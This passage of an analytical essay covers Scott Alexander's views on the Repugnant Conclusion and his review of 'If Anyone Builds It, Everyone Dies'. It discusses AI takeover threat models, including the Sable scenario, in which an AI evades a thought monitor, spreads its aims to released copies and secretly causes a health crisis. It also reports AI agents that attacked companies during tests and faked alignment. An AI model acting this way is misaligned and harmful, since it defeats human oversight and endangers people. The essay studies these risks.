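
So about 100 million people at 0.02 are better than 1,000 people at 90. The proof doesn't rely on the claim that creating happy people is good, so Alexander can't escape it by denying that. Under his first rule, step 2 fails because 100 million slightly bad additions outweigh a single worse one. Under his second rule, step 2 holds, but step 1 fails if the ban on creating people below zero is absolute. An empty world is then also better than one with billions of very happy people and a single person at −1, a result that *Population Ethics Meets Genetic Enhancement* also raises as an objection to his view.

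Philosophers disagree about which condition to give up. According to *Population ethics is a big deal*, the introduction to an online quiz on the subject, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is transitive, while Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the Repugnant Conclusion. If "better than" is not transitive, C can be better than B and B better than A without C being better than A.

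### The twenty-nine signatories

Alexander writes that MacAskill sees no solution except to agree to create as many people as possible, even at happiness 0.001. The book is less definite. Hoel (2022), in *We owe the future, but why?*, quotes MacAskill as saying that he "inclines towards" accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, that many other philosophers reject one of the premises instead, and that nobody should be extremely confident of any view in population ethics. Hoel himself criticizes the book. He thinks utilitarians go wrong by treating good and evil as heaps of dirt that can always be traded against each other.

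MacAskill supports his view by citing the joint statement. Alexander says he hates to contradict twenty-nine philosophers but has "never found any of this convincing". A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post complained that Alexander had misunderstood the statement. In it, Zuber and colleagues agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but they expressly neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself, and they leave open whether avoiding it is desirable.

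The commenter is only partly right. Alexander quotes MacAskill's accurate summary of the statement just before disagreeing with it. He thinks any argument that leads to the conclusion should be rejected for that reason alone, which the signatories deny. But he writes as if they were recommending the crowded world, and he doesn't answer their reasons for distrusting his intuition. They suggest that people can't picture very large numbers and are bad at adding up small ones. They also suggest that people may imagine themselves in both worlds and naturally prefer to live in the happier one, or may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life. Alexander had said that he minded people being worse off than they could have been, however good their lives were, so the last suggestion doesn't apply to him, though the others might.

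The signatories end by citing Parfit, who decided late in life that his earlier reasoning about the conclusion was mistaken. He wrote, "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." Alexander's follow-up post gives a fair answer to this. He has two conflicting intuitions, that each step of the argument is valid and that the result is bad, and he is surer of the second. Rejecting a premise because of what it implies is ordinary reasoning, and people do it whenever a clever proof seems to show that one equals two. But somebody who has found the mistake in such a proof can say where it is, while Alexander admits he isn't sure what to reject.

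### Staying in World A

In his review of *What We Owe the Future*, Alexander refuses the Repugnant Conclusion even if he can't find moral rules that justify refusing it. If MacAskill can prove that Alexander's rules require seagulls to peck out his eyes, Alexander will switch to other rules, and if every set of rules has terrible implications, he will refuse to extend them that far. If someone offers to improve World A, which holds five billion very happy people, he will ask whether the series of offers ends with the seagulls, and if it does he will decline the first one. He accepts that this gives up some possible happiness, and says anyone who wants to complain can find him in World A with his "4,999,999,999 blissfully happy friends".

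Refusing the first step keeps Alexander out of the crowded world, but the argument is about which worlds are better, and nobody in it has to move from one to the next. Alexander made this point in the follow-up post, when a reader complained that evening out happiness was communism. He told the reader to imagine being offered World C first. Hardly anyone would then swap it for World B, where half the people are a little happier and the other half much less happy. This is a good defence of the step from B to C, but Alexander still needs to say what is wrong with the step from A to B, which he describes as looking "so much obviously better".

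One way to turn Alexander's refusal into an answer comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who suggested that anyone who creates people also creates obligations to them. World B must then be judged partly by what its first five billion people will later owe the rest. B is fine if nothing follows it, but A is better if C does. The drawback is that the ranking of two worlds depends on what else is available. Carlsmith compares this to someone who picks chocolate over vanilla, hears that there is also strawberry, and pays to switch to vanilla.

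Carlsmith bases the argument on three principles. Improving everybody's life and adding some worthwhile lives is an improvement. For a fixed population, a change that raises the total, the average and equality is an improvement. "Better than" is transitive. Given these principles, two steps lead to the crowded world. The first raises everyone in World A from 99 to 100 and adds 100 trillion people at 0.005. The second puts everyone at 0.01, which raises both the total and the average very slightly. Alexander had imagined a chain of twenty-eight switches, with plenty of time to see the bad outcome coming, but here he would have to refuse either a gain for everybody alive or a gain in both equality and average happiness.

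Carlsmith still has some sympathy for Alexander. He agrees that nobody can force Alexander to leave World A, and he thinks Alexander is resisting coercion by philosophy he doesn't believe. Carlsmith also gives little weight to the standard argument that people with circular preferences would pay to go from A to B to C and back to A. They could notice what was happening and stop, and giving up a preference they care about can be worse than losing a few dollars. But he doesn't think anyone can opt out of consistency, because a person who decides both to buy a suit and not to buy it will still either buy it or not.

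Chappell is less forgiving of people who won't commit to a position, writing that "gaps in a theory shouldn't be mistaken for solutions". *Puzzles for Some*, a reply to him, argues that these are problems only for people tempted by very formal moral theories, which rest on extra assumptions that others may reject. That view would suit Alexander, but he had already adopted some of the formal theory by rating happiness from −100 to 100 and comparing averages.

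He also needs to explain why extinction would be extra bad, which is a realistic question. In his dispute with Lifland over priorities, he had said it would be, even compared with many billions of deaths. But if there is no moral reason to create happy people, it's hard to see what is extra bad about there being no more of them. The follow-up post has the start of an answer. Alexander imagines a splendid civilisation spread across the galaxy, full of monuments and scientific work, with only five thousand people in it. He also imagines Jonesboro, Arkansas, with its 80,000 people, preserved for ever as it is now. He prefers the galactic civilisation, and doubts that its people's happier lives explain why. So he does value something about the future besides the people in it, and extinction would destroy that too. He gives no rule for weighing it against anything else, and says he would rather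 leave this part of ethics vague until someone finds rules that don't violate his intuitions so blatantly.

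## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: why Alexander rejected near-certain doom

Alexander had believed that AI might kill everyone long before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his review is mostly about how likely this is and how suddenly it could happen. He calls the book impressive and would comfortably recommend it to ordinary people as an introduction. But he calls himself "a boring moderate" with a p(doom) below 25 per cent, compared with the 95 to 99 per cent he attributes to MIRI.

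### The case they share

In the Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander summarizes the basic case in one paragraph. Nobody really knows how to give an AI specific goals. So far companies have added superficial habits of obedience and trusted that their systems are too dumb for mistakes to matter much. But the systems are getting smarter quickly and may at some point be smarter than people. If that happens, AI may eventually replace humans, much as in Russell's comparison with chimpanzees.

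Alexander doesn't go through this in more depth because it feels boring and pointless to him, and he half apologises for that. He reports that 66 per cent of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20 per cent had never heard of it, so a few chapters on the subject would be new to most people.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly make the same case, with parables. In one, gods play a board game with the species they have designed, and the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The others can't see how, since hominids have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god asks where in the creature's metabolism the rocket fuel comes from. A player who looked only at the animals' bodies would never have guessed that one species would reach the moon, and people may be just as bad at guessing what a smarter machine could do.

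Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on another step, the claim that an AI will end up with goals its makers didn't intend. Alexander wondered whether this is the step most people doubt, but he thought they argued it remarkably well.

### Evolution and Mink

In their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes. It produced a messy collection of drives, such as hunger, lust and a wish for status, which tended to lead to children in the conditions of the time. The conditions have changed but the drives haven't, and people now chase quantum gravity, Buddhist enlightenment, Hollywood careers or fentanyl. Some join celibate monasteries, and many use contraception. Anyone can explain afterwards how each of these desires grew out of reproduction, but nobody could have predicted them. Yudkowsky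 and Soares expect that a company will train an AI to follow commands or keep users chatting, and that the AI's actual goals will be about as far from that as modern life is from having as many children as possible.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, which the book calls much too simple to be realistic, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages, and forces them to chat all day and say how delightful it is. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills all the humans and builds better ones. With a slightly bigger complication, certain strings of gibberish please it more than any conversation, much as opioids please people more than ordinary rewards do, so it spends eternity receiving them. With a big complication, it comes to prefer angry partners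 to happy ones for reasons nobody could explain, just as nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a real system would have many complications at once, and that its makers wouldn't find out. While Mink is weak, it says it wants pleasant chats with humans, because saying so keeps the company happy. It might even be sincere, like a woman who has never heard of opioids saying she doesn't want heroin. Its makers would see what it really wanted only once it was strong enough to get it.

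The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog accepts the comparison as an intuition pump. But in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he says it can't be decisive unless Yudkowsky and Soares address the ways evolution differs from AI training, and that they mostly didn't. (A commenter replied that they had put such arguments in the book's online appendices.) Natural selection couldn't test people for unwanted desires, choose what they read as children, or retrain them when they discovered contraception, and engineers can do a version of each with AI. But MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) notes that engineers can also aim directly at ability in mathematics or engineering, which evolution never did. That could make a machine capable much faster without making its goals any better.

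Collier objects more specifically that the most advanced AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and that their motives haven't looked very alien when they have misbehaved so far. For example, chatbots flatter people into dependency because flattery keeps people chatting and makes the company money. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher answers that nobody knows what these systems' motives are, or whether they have any. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney sounded like a jealous lover when it tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but it may not have felt jealousy or wanted his love.

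The comparison with evolution shows that a powerful process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want something else. This could happen again, perhaps with strange results, but one case can't show that it will happen 99 times out of 100. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. This is somewhat unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss real systems that cheated on programming tasks or pretended to share their makers' aims. Those cases show that training goes wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Alexander about how often it will go wrong badly enough to kill everyone.

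### Five steps to disaster, or five to survival

Alexander thinks the one reasonable reply to the basic case is that it depends on a chain of many assumptions, each of which might be false or take a very long time to come true. If smarter-than-human AI is decades away, and needs more decades to spread through the economy and longer still to overcome the advantages people start with, the danger might be a century off. By then people may know how to deal with it. But he says it is hard to choose probabilities for these assumptions that put the chance of the full nightmare within the next ten years below 5 to 10 per cent.

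Alexander gives no worked example, but suppose that disaster takes five independent steps: somebody builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, nobody corrects them in time, it tries to take control, and it succeeds. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so disaster probably doesn't happen even though every step is likely. For disaster to be 95 per cent likely, each step would need a probability of 0.99.

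In the review, Alexander uses the chain only against people who dismiss the danger. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because someone who is 95 per cent sure of disaster can't have much doubt about any step.

Soares answered this before he wrote the book. He thinks people who reason this way have it backwards, because most possible outcomes are ruin and survival needs many things to go right. Engineers have to solve the technical problem, the teams building the AI have to work well together, and the world has to coordinate, all under time pressure. MIRI argues similarly about machines' abilities. Machines could have several separate advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical skill, and any one of them might be enough for machines to pull ahead quickly, so casting doubt on one doesn't refute the argument.

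The same arithmetic gives opposite results depending on which outcome needs the five steps:

| Probability of each step | Chance of disaster if disaster needs all five | Chance of disaster if survival needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.63 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% |

If survival requires winning five coin flips in a row, the chance of disaster is 97 per cent, which is in the range Alexander attributes to MIRI.

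But the steps aren't independent. Suppose nobody knows whether AI is fundamentally hard or fairly easy to control, and each is equally likely. If it's hard, each of the five steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.95, and if it's easy, 0.3. The average is 0.625, and a sceptic who multiplied five of these averages together would get about 10 per cent. The right answer is about 39 per cent, halfway between 77 per cent (the hard case) and almost nothing (the easy case).

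The correction also lowers the pessimist's estimate. If each of the five requirements for survival has a probability of 0.95 when AI is easy to control and 0.3 when it's hard, and the two cases are equally likely, multiplying the averages puts the chance of disaster at about 90 per cent. The correct figure is about 61 per cent. Someone unsure which case is true should end up nearer the middle than either the optimist's or the pessimist's multiplication suggests.

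Soares has warned others about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of listing many stages, giving each a lowish probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. He admits that his own requirements are correlated, since a world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He also allows that, however many problems he lists, the chance of survival is at least the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, partly because the American government handled COVID so badly, and he still puts the risk of ruin above 90 per cent. So his confidence depends less on a chain of steps than on a forecast of how well the world will handle something new. It's hard to see how anyone could be more than 90 per cent sure of such a forecast.

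Alexander's lower limit isn't as firm as he makes it sound either. If disaster requires five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is about 3 per cent, and someone could believe that without being especially bad at probability. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent. He gives a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and about a 70 per cent chance that they don't turn out catastrophically misaligned by default. That leaves 27 per cent, which his other reasons for hope have to reduce to a tenth of that figure. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that he is much more confident than many people he respects, including Alexander. But even Bentham's Bulldog thinks the risk is serious enough to justify major action, so Alexander's argument is not much weaker if his limit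 is a few points too high.

The same reply says critics misunderstand the book when they call it overconfident, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of this. That's a fair description of the text, but a writer who says something will happen, without a "probably", is inviting readers to be sure of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI and largely agrees with the book, avoids this by saying that if anyone builds it, everyone *probably* dies.

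The difference matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that someone who can't be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to superintelligence will end well already accepts that there is a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for this, and that he knows nobody who thinks both that the risk is 10 per cent and that a global moratorium is the only viable way to reduce it.

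### Why people shrug

Alexander complains that most people answer the case for worry with what he calls "insane moon" arguments instead of the reasonable reply. Some cite a past prediction that failed, as if no prediction had ever come true. Some cite a mathematical result that supposedly rules out true intelligence, but can't explain why it doesn't rule out human intelligence. Others say the real danger is something else, such as tech oligarchs or climate change, as if only one thing could be dangerous at a time.

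Alexander's theory is that people reject the claim about AI because it isn't obviously true and, if it were true, it would change everything, which would be inconvenient. They conclude that it must be false and then look for a respectable reason. He notices himself doing the same with other warnings. Some people claim that sperm counts are falling so fast that in about twenty years couples won't be able to conceive naturally. Others warn that insects are dying off and the food chain will collapse, or that there will soon be too few young people to support the old. All of them can argue that nobody should be more than 90 per cent sure they are wrong, and that even a 5 or 10 per cent risk of such a disaster might justify treating it as an emergency. Alexander looks into some of these claims fairly briefly and carries on as before.

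Alexander's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent can't settle the matter alone, because by the same reasoning people would panic about a dozen things at once. Ignoring such alarms has sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been far worse. But when COVID was still limited to China, the media kept telling people that the danger was speculative, although the virus was obviously going to spread, and the United States was unprepared when it arrived.

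Alexander relies on practical wisdom rather than a rule to tell these cases apart. He means the judgment that keeps people from calling an ambulance for a twinge in the toe but makes them call one if blood pours out of their eyes. Using that judgment, he concludes that the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes of every kind, and that AI is a better reason for concern than falling sperm counts. He adds that people need to act before a superintelligence exists, because afterward it could easily outmaneuver them.

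That last reason is good. If sperm counts keep falling, doctors will notice and people will have years to respond, partly with existing fertility treatments, whereas people who wait too long to deal with a superintelligence may not get another chance. His claim that AI is the better-founded worry is weaker, because he only asserts it. He imagines a sceptic telling him that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade, and that he is now too old to want a second one.

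Even if people need to act early, it's unclear how early. Alexander describes what he and other moderates want to do for now: keep AI companies honest, help the responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI systems come to have goals. They would decide on the rest once the dangerous kind of AI was closer and the threat was clearer. This is a more active version of the watchful waiting that people apply to sperm counts and insects. It's sensible if the danger becomes clear while people can still do something about it, but reckless otherwise. So AI deserves more action than those problems get, but how much more depends on how suddenly a dangerous AI would appear.

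### Sable

In the middle of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which a company called Galvanic (DeepAI in Alexander's review) builds an AI named Sable. Sable becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, a technique they call "parallel scaling". Galvanic uses all its chips for sixteen hours to test Sable on hard mathematics problems, while a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. During the run, Sable starts thinking in a way the monitor can't follow, and decides to improve itself and get free.

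Galvanic plans to sell only a weaker version of Sable, but Sable finds a way to pass its new aims on to that version. After the release, some of the copies find one another, set up an unmonitored Sable, and collect money, computers and human helpers. Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the power on. It secretly causes a worldwide health crisis, and people give it more and more computing power so it can help them. Once it can manage without humans, it becomes superintelligent and they die, possibly as a side effect of its factories.

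Alexander disliked almost everything about the Sable scenario. He had joined the AI 2027 team because he thought they had worked out how to write about superintelligence without sounding like bad science fiction, and he thought this scenario belonged to the period before that. His main objection is to parallel scaling. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but it turns a story in which many competing AIs improve over several years into one in which a single AI goes from safe to dangerous at a particular moment, which is the point he and MIRI disagree about. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it except "to rig the game in their favor".

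Alexander was partly wrong about whether anything similar existed. Graphcore Research's *Parallel Scaling Laws for Language Models* summarises work by researchers at Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, who ran several copies of a model side by side, each with a different learned prefix, and found that together they performed like one larger model. Mowshowitz also saw early signs of the technique in Deep Think, a Google system that appeared after Yudkowsky and Soares had written the story. But in the Qwen work the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 helps about as much as going from one to two. A technique like that wouldn't turn a safe AI into a dangerous one overnight. Sable needs a much stronger kind, and the book doesn't give a reason to expect it.

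Yudkowsky and Soares say they were trying to be cautious. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they describe Sable's story as especially slow and comprehensible among the plausible scenarios. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped to the end. They remind readers that most people learned of the atomic bomb the morning after one fell on Hiroshima. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that Sable doesn't become vastly superintelligent until humans have already lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left out an earlier jump to vast superintelligence to show that the danger doesn't depend on it.

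Both descriptions of the story are accurate. Sable takes over slowly, but the change that makes it dangerous happens in one night. Alexander cares about that night because his hopes depend on people having time to catch a misbehaving AI and learn from it.

The story can work without the technique. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video team retold it with an AI more like today's, which runs as many separate copies and reasons in written text. The team wanted to show that stronger versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough. Their version answers Alexander's complaint about plausibility, but it also gives the humans in the story a better chance, because they can read the AI's reasoning, at least as long as it writes down what it is really thinking.

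Alexander's other complaint is that the story is melodramatic. Sable has sixteen hours to save itself, steals cryptocurrency, and has human admirers who think it's their boyfriend, and at each twist a reader can decide that the story sounds crazy. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering people who told them around 2005 that nobody would be stupid enough to connect an AI to the internet or let it run a factory. Companies now compete to do these things, so he thinks the right answer is "lol". Mowshowitz also expects people to hand over control without much of a crisis, but he defends the drama because the story also has to work on readers who know little about AI and will assume that nobody would be so foolish.

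### Sudden or gradual

Alexander had followed this argument since 2008. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, he recalls reading Robin Hanson's blog debate with Yudkowsky that year, a few months after he discovered the rationalists. Hanson thought AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many inventions over decades, each making the next possible. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change.

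AI 2027 is faster than Hanson's picture but still gradual. Alexander calls it a boring story, and means this as praise. In it, an AI slowly becomes misaligned during testing and stays that way. The company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people gradually let it run the economy because that makes economic sense. The labs have some time to examine their systems and might notice what is wrong.

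Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe the labs would waste this time, and that they really do imagine a single AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice. He has argued with them about it, but writes that he doesn't understand why they believe this. He can only refer readers to the pair's essay on the "sharp left turn" and hope they understand it better than he does.

In that essay, Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise, so that a system with some skills quickly acquires many others. He expects that whatever had kept it well behaved won't generalise in the same way. His central analogy is again human evolution. The intelligence that helped people survive on the savannah also let them build rockets, but the drives that used to produce children stopped reliably producing them. Alexander had admired this comparison when it was about goals, but he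 couldn't follow it here.

Alexander's doubt is reasonable. Human abilities did outrun human drives, but over a very long time. The hominid-god in the parable asks for two million years to reach the moon. That is fast for evolution, but AI researchers test their systems every few weeks and could notice a change that takes a year. The comparison with evolution doesn't show whether such a change could happen in an AI between two tests.

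Collier thinks the book depends on a sudden takeoff, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain it, let alone defend it. They say humanity will get only one real try at aligning a superintelligence, and that nobody solves a hard technical problem on the first try. She replies that if progress is continuous, people can practise on systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, and she notes that it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

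The MIRI researcher who replied to her agrees with him. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and had time to launch only one mission, lessons from earlier spacecraft would help, but they would still get one try. He argues that the same is true of AI because failure would be global, lethal and impossible to undo. Weaker systems only give people practice at an easier task. A weak AI has no reason to plot against people if it would certainly lose, so the first AI strong enough to win might also be the first to plot seriously. He adds that continuous progress needn't be slow, since AI 2027 follows existing trends into an intelligence explosion.

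This is the best argument on MIRI's side. Alexander could be right that progress will be gradual, but he treats that as reassuring in itself, and it isn't if the lessons from weaker systems stop applying at the crucial point. Still, engineers often succeed at things they can try only once, when their earlier, smaller trials were enough like the real one. Nobody knows whether trials on weaker AI systems will be similar enough, so 95 per cent confidence in failure isn't justified.

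In the comments, Collier withdrew some of her wording about the intelligence explosion but kept her main objection, that not every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a wide range in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't defeat everybody at once, because some of the obstacles aren't problems of intelligence. Biologists told her, for example, that the laboratory work in takeover stories would take many slow experiments. She thinks the outcome in that range would depend a lot on how people responded. She also complained that the book settles who wins through its choice of adjectives, by calling safeguards "shallow" and the AI's abilities "deep".

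The MIRI researcher replied that he agreed the book doesn't establish that everyone will certainly die, and said he'd be surprised if it brought a reader up to Yudkowsky's level of confidence. He hopes it will persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, which Alexander already thought.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more precise about where the argument falls short. He is very sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But the people who build it may have had powerful AI for years, and may have seen it do harmful things that nobody intended. To get from that claim to the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that none of this would change the outcome, and he says they hardly discuss it. He used to make a version of their argument,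 before he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He still recommends the book to general readers.

Shlegeris supplies the reasoning that is missing from Alexander's review. Alexander said he didn't understand why MIRI expected a sudden change, which is honest but isn't a reason to think it won't happen. These objections all count against an estimate of 95 per cent, but none of them leads to a figure under 25, and Alexander never says how he arrived at his own.

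### Early warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there might be warnings, but in *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the book's website in August 2025, they doubt that people would make good use of them. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. But when an AI misbehaves, its makers can't trace the cause. They retrain it until the bad behaviour is rare, and the next incident is less of a surprise.

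They also expect any warning to be ambiguous. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, and a superintelligence won't make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. So the warning would come from a much weaker system, and companies could blame that system's weakness and promise that a smarter one would behave better. COVID killed millions of people and may have started in a laboratory, yet it didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings from pandemics, weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none of them would lead to an adequate response.

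Events in 2026 have tested both views a little. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in July. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models. A gradualist can say that this is what Alexander's moderates were waiting for, because AI systems misbehaved while they were still weak enough to stop, independent investigators found out what they had done, and the companies halted work they wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that they predicted this. OpenAI said its largest planned training run had resumed by the end of August, and the Press Trust of India reported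 that another of its agents got around its restrictions in September. The incidents make it less likely that one AI will go from harmless to dangerous before anybody notices, which is how Alexander understands MIRI's view. But these agents got caught, so the incidents can't show how an AI clever enough to avoid detection would behave.

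## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the proposed ban and the appeal to the public

Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust people to learn enough from early incidents, so they want governments to stop the research now. The last part of their book explains how. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander boils the plan down to six points:

1. The leading countries sign a treaty that bans further AI progress.
2. Anyone who puts together a large group of AI chips has to let inspectors check that nobody is training an AI on it. People without a licence can own only a few chips, maybe fewer than ten.
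3. Governments ban research that makes training more efficient, since it would let people train powerful AIs on fewer and fewer chips.
4. They use the normal tools of arms control to stop rogue states from building AI, including military strikes if nothing else works.
5. If a rogue state threatens nuclear war in response, they bomb its data centres anyway.
6. They keep this up for decades but not for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares are vague about how to use the time, though they hint at making some humans more intelligent and setting them to work on AI safety.

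### Chips and training runs

The book's website has a fuller version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, run by a fifteen-seat council that always includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. The limit is twice the one in the book, and the drafters call their numbers guesses.

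The draft also limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 of these per second, so it's possible to work out how the two limits fit together:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week |
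| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report it first; the agency can monitor or pause it | A week to two years |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The chip limit is therefore the main barrier to large training runs, because someone with an undeclared set of chips would have to run it at full capacity for two years. It does much less to prevent further training of existing AI systems. The draft caps that training at 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about ten weeks.

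These numbers are also the reason for the ban on efficiency research. If somebody found a training method ten times as efficient, people could do in ten weeks on undeclared chips what used to take two years. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the agency change the limits immediately, and the change can last thirty days before it needs the council's approval. The research ban looks like the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a mathematician is thinking about.

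Alexander says the plan more or less copies the approach used for nuclear weapons, and he never doubted that the major countries could run a decent arms-control regime once they had agreed on one. But a decent regime might not be enough. The drafters point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb. Although the world has survived those failures, it would not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

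### What Alexander agreed to

Alexander thinks the response Yudkowsky and Soares propose fits the threat "given their assumptions". They say outright that data centres are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and if that is true, it makes sense to treat them as such. But Alexander puts the risk far lower and doesn't endorse the ban.

Someone could accept the claim in the title and still oppose the treaty because they think it would fail or that countries would sign it and cheat. Many people who would ban AI have never thought about superintelligence and just want to keep their jobs.

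How much of the plan a person should accept also depends on how likely she thinks it is that AI would kill everybody. Suppose a nuclear-armed state is about to finish a superintelligence, and bombing its data centre would stop it but carry a 30 per cent chance of a war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll from bombing is then 15 per cent of everyone alive. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure that the AI would kill everybody should bomb, but somebody who puts the chance at 10 per cent shouldn't, unless she thinks extinction is a good deal worse than the deaths it involves. Accepting the fifth point on Alexander's list therefore requires something close to the book's level of confidence.

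A treaty that the major powers sign willingly can be justified by a lower probability of catastrophe, because the main loss is whatever good the AI would have done. MIRI's technical governance team uses this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which asks how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement is also milder than the book's title, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

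Alexander's one criticism of the plan is that Yudkowsky and Soares spend too much time on controlling chips. He objects partly because their bad-faith critics love to say that Yudkowsky wants to start nuclear wars. Alexander would have written that countries should follow the standard arms-control playbook, told interested readers to look it up, and moved on. He says that nobody plans to start World War III over Iranian centrifuges either, and that the playbook only requires countries to "at least credibly bluff".

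This is good advice about publicity, but it would have left out the fact that Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a state that does. By Alexander's own account, they want the coalition to bomb that state anyway, not just threaten to. The draft treaty says that one superintelligence outside the treaty is as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange "and must be treated accordingly". Readers who had heard only about a standard playbook would have reason to feel misled.

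His other reason is better. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares gloss over how they would get the major countries to agree in the first place, and he compares the section on chips to socialists debating which jobs they'll each have in the commune after the revolution.

The final chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* briefly explains how to bring about a ban. It asks people in power to say publicly that their country would stop if the others did. A country gives up nothing by saying this, and once enough countries have said it, none would fall behind by stopping. The book asks everyone else to do ordinary political work, such as talking to people, protesting, voting, persuading colleagues, and writing good journalism about technology. This could work, but it depends on persuading many people, which is the book's purpose.

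### A ritual object

Alexander opens his 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Astral Codex Ten with an academic who asked whether he was writing a book. Alexander said no, he could communicate fine by blogging, and the academic looked at him as if he were a moron. The academic explained that writing a book is an excuse for a public relations campaign. An author can hire a publicist, go on talk shows, give a TED talk and testify before Congress, and nobody cares whether the pages are filler text. Alexander calls the book "a ritual object" that powers a media blitz, which burns about a paragraph into people's minds. He says MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare by that standard.

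He uses the phrase again in 2025, after judging *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a book, to ask how it might work as a campaign. The launch resembled a campaign. According to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025), Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the New York Times and interviewed him on the podcast Hard Fork, Semafor interviewed both men, Soares went on Steve Bannon's show War Room, and The Atlantic ran an edited excerpt from the second chapter.

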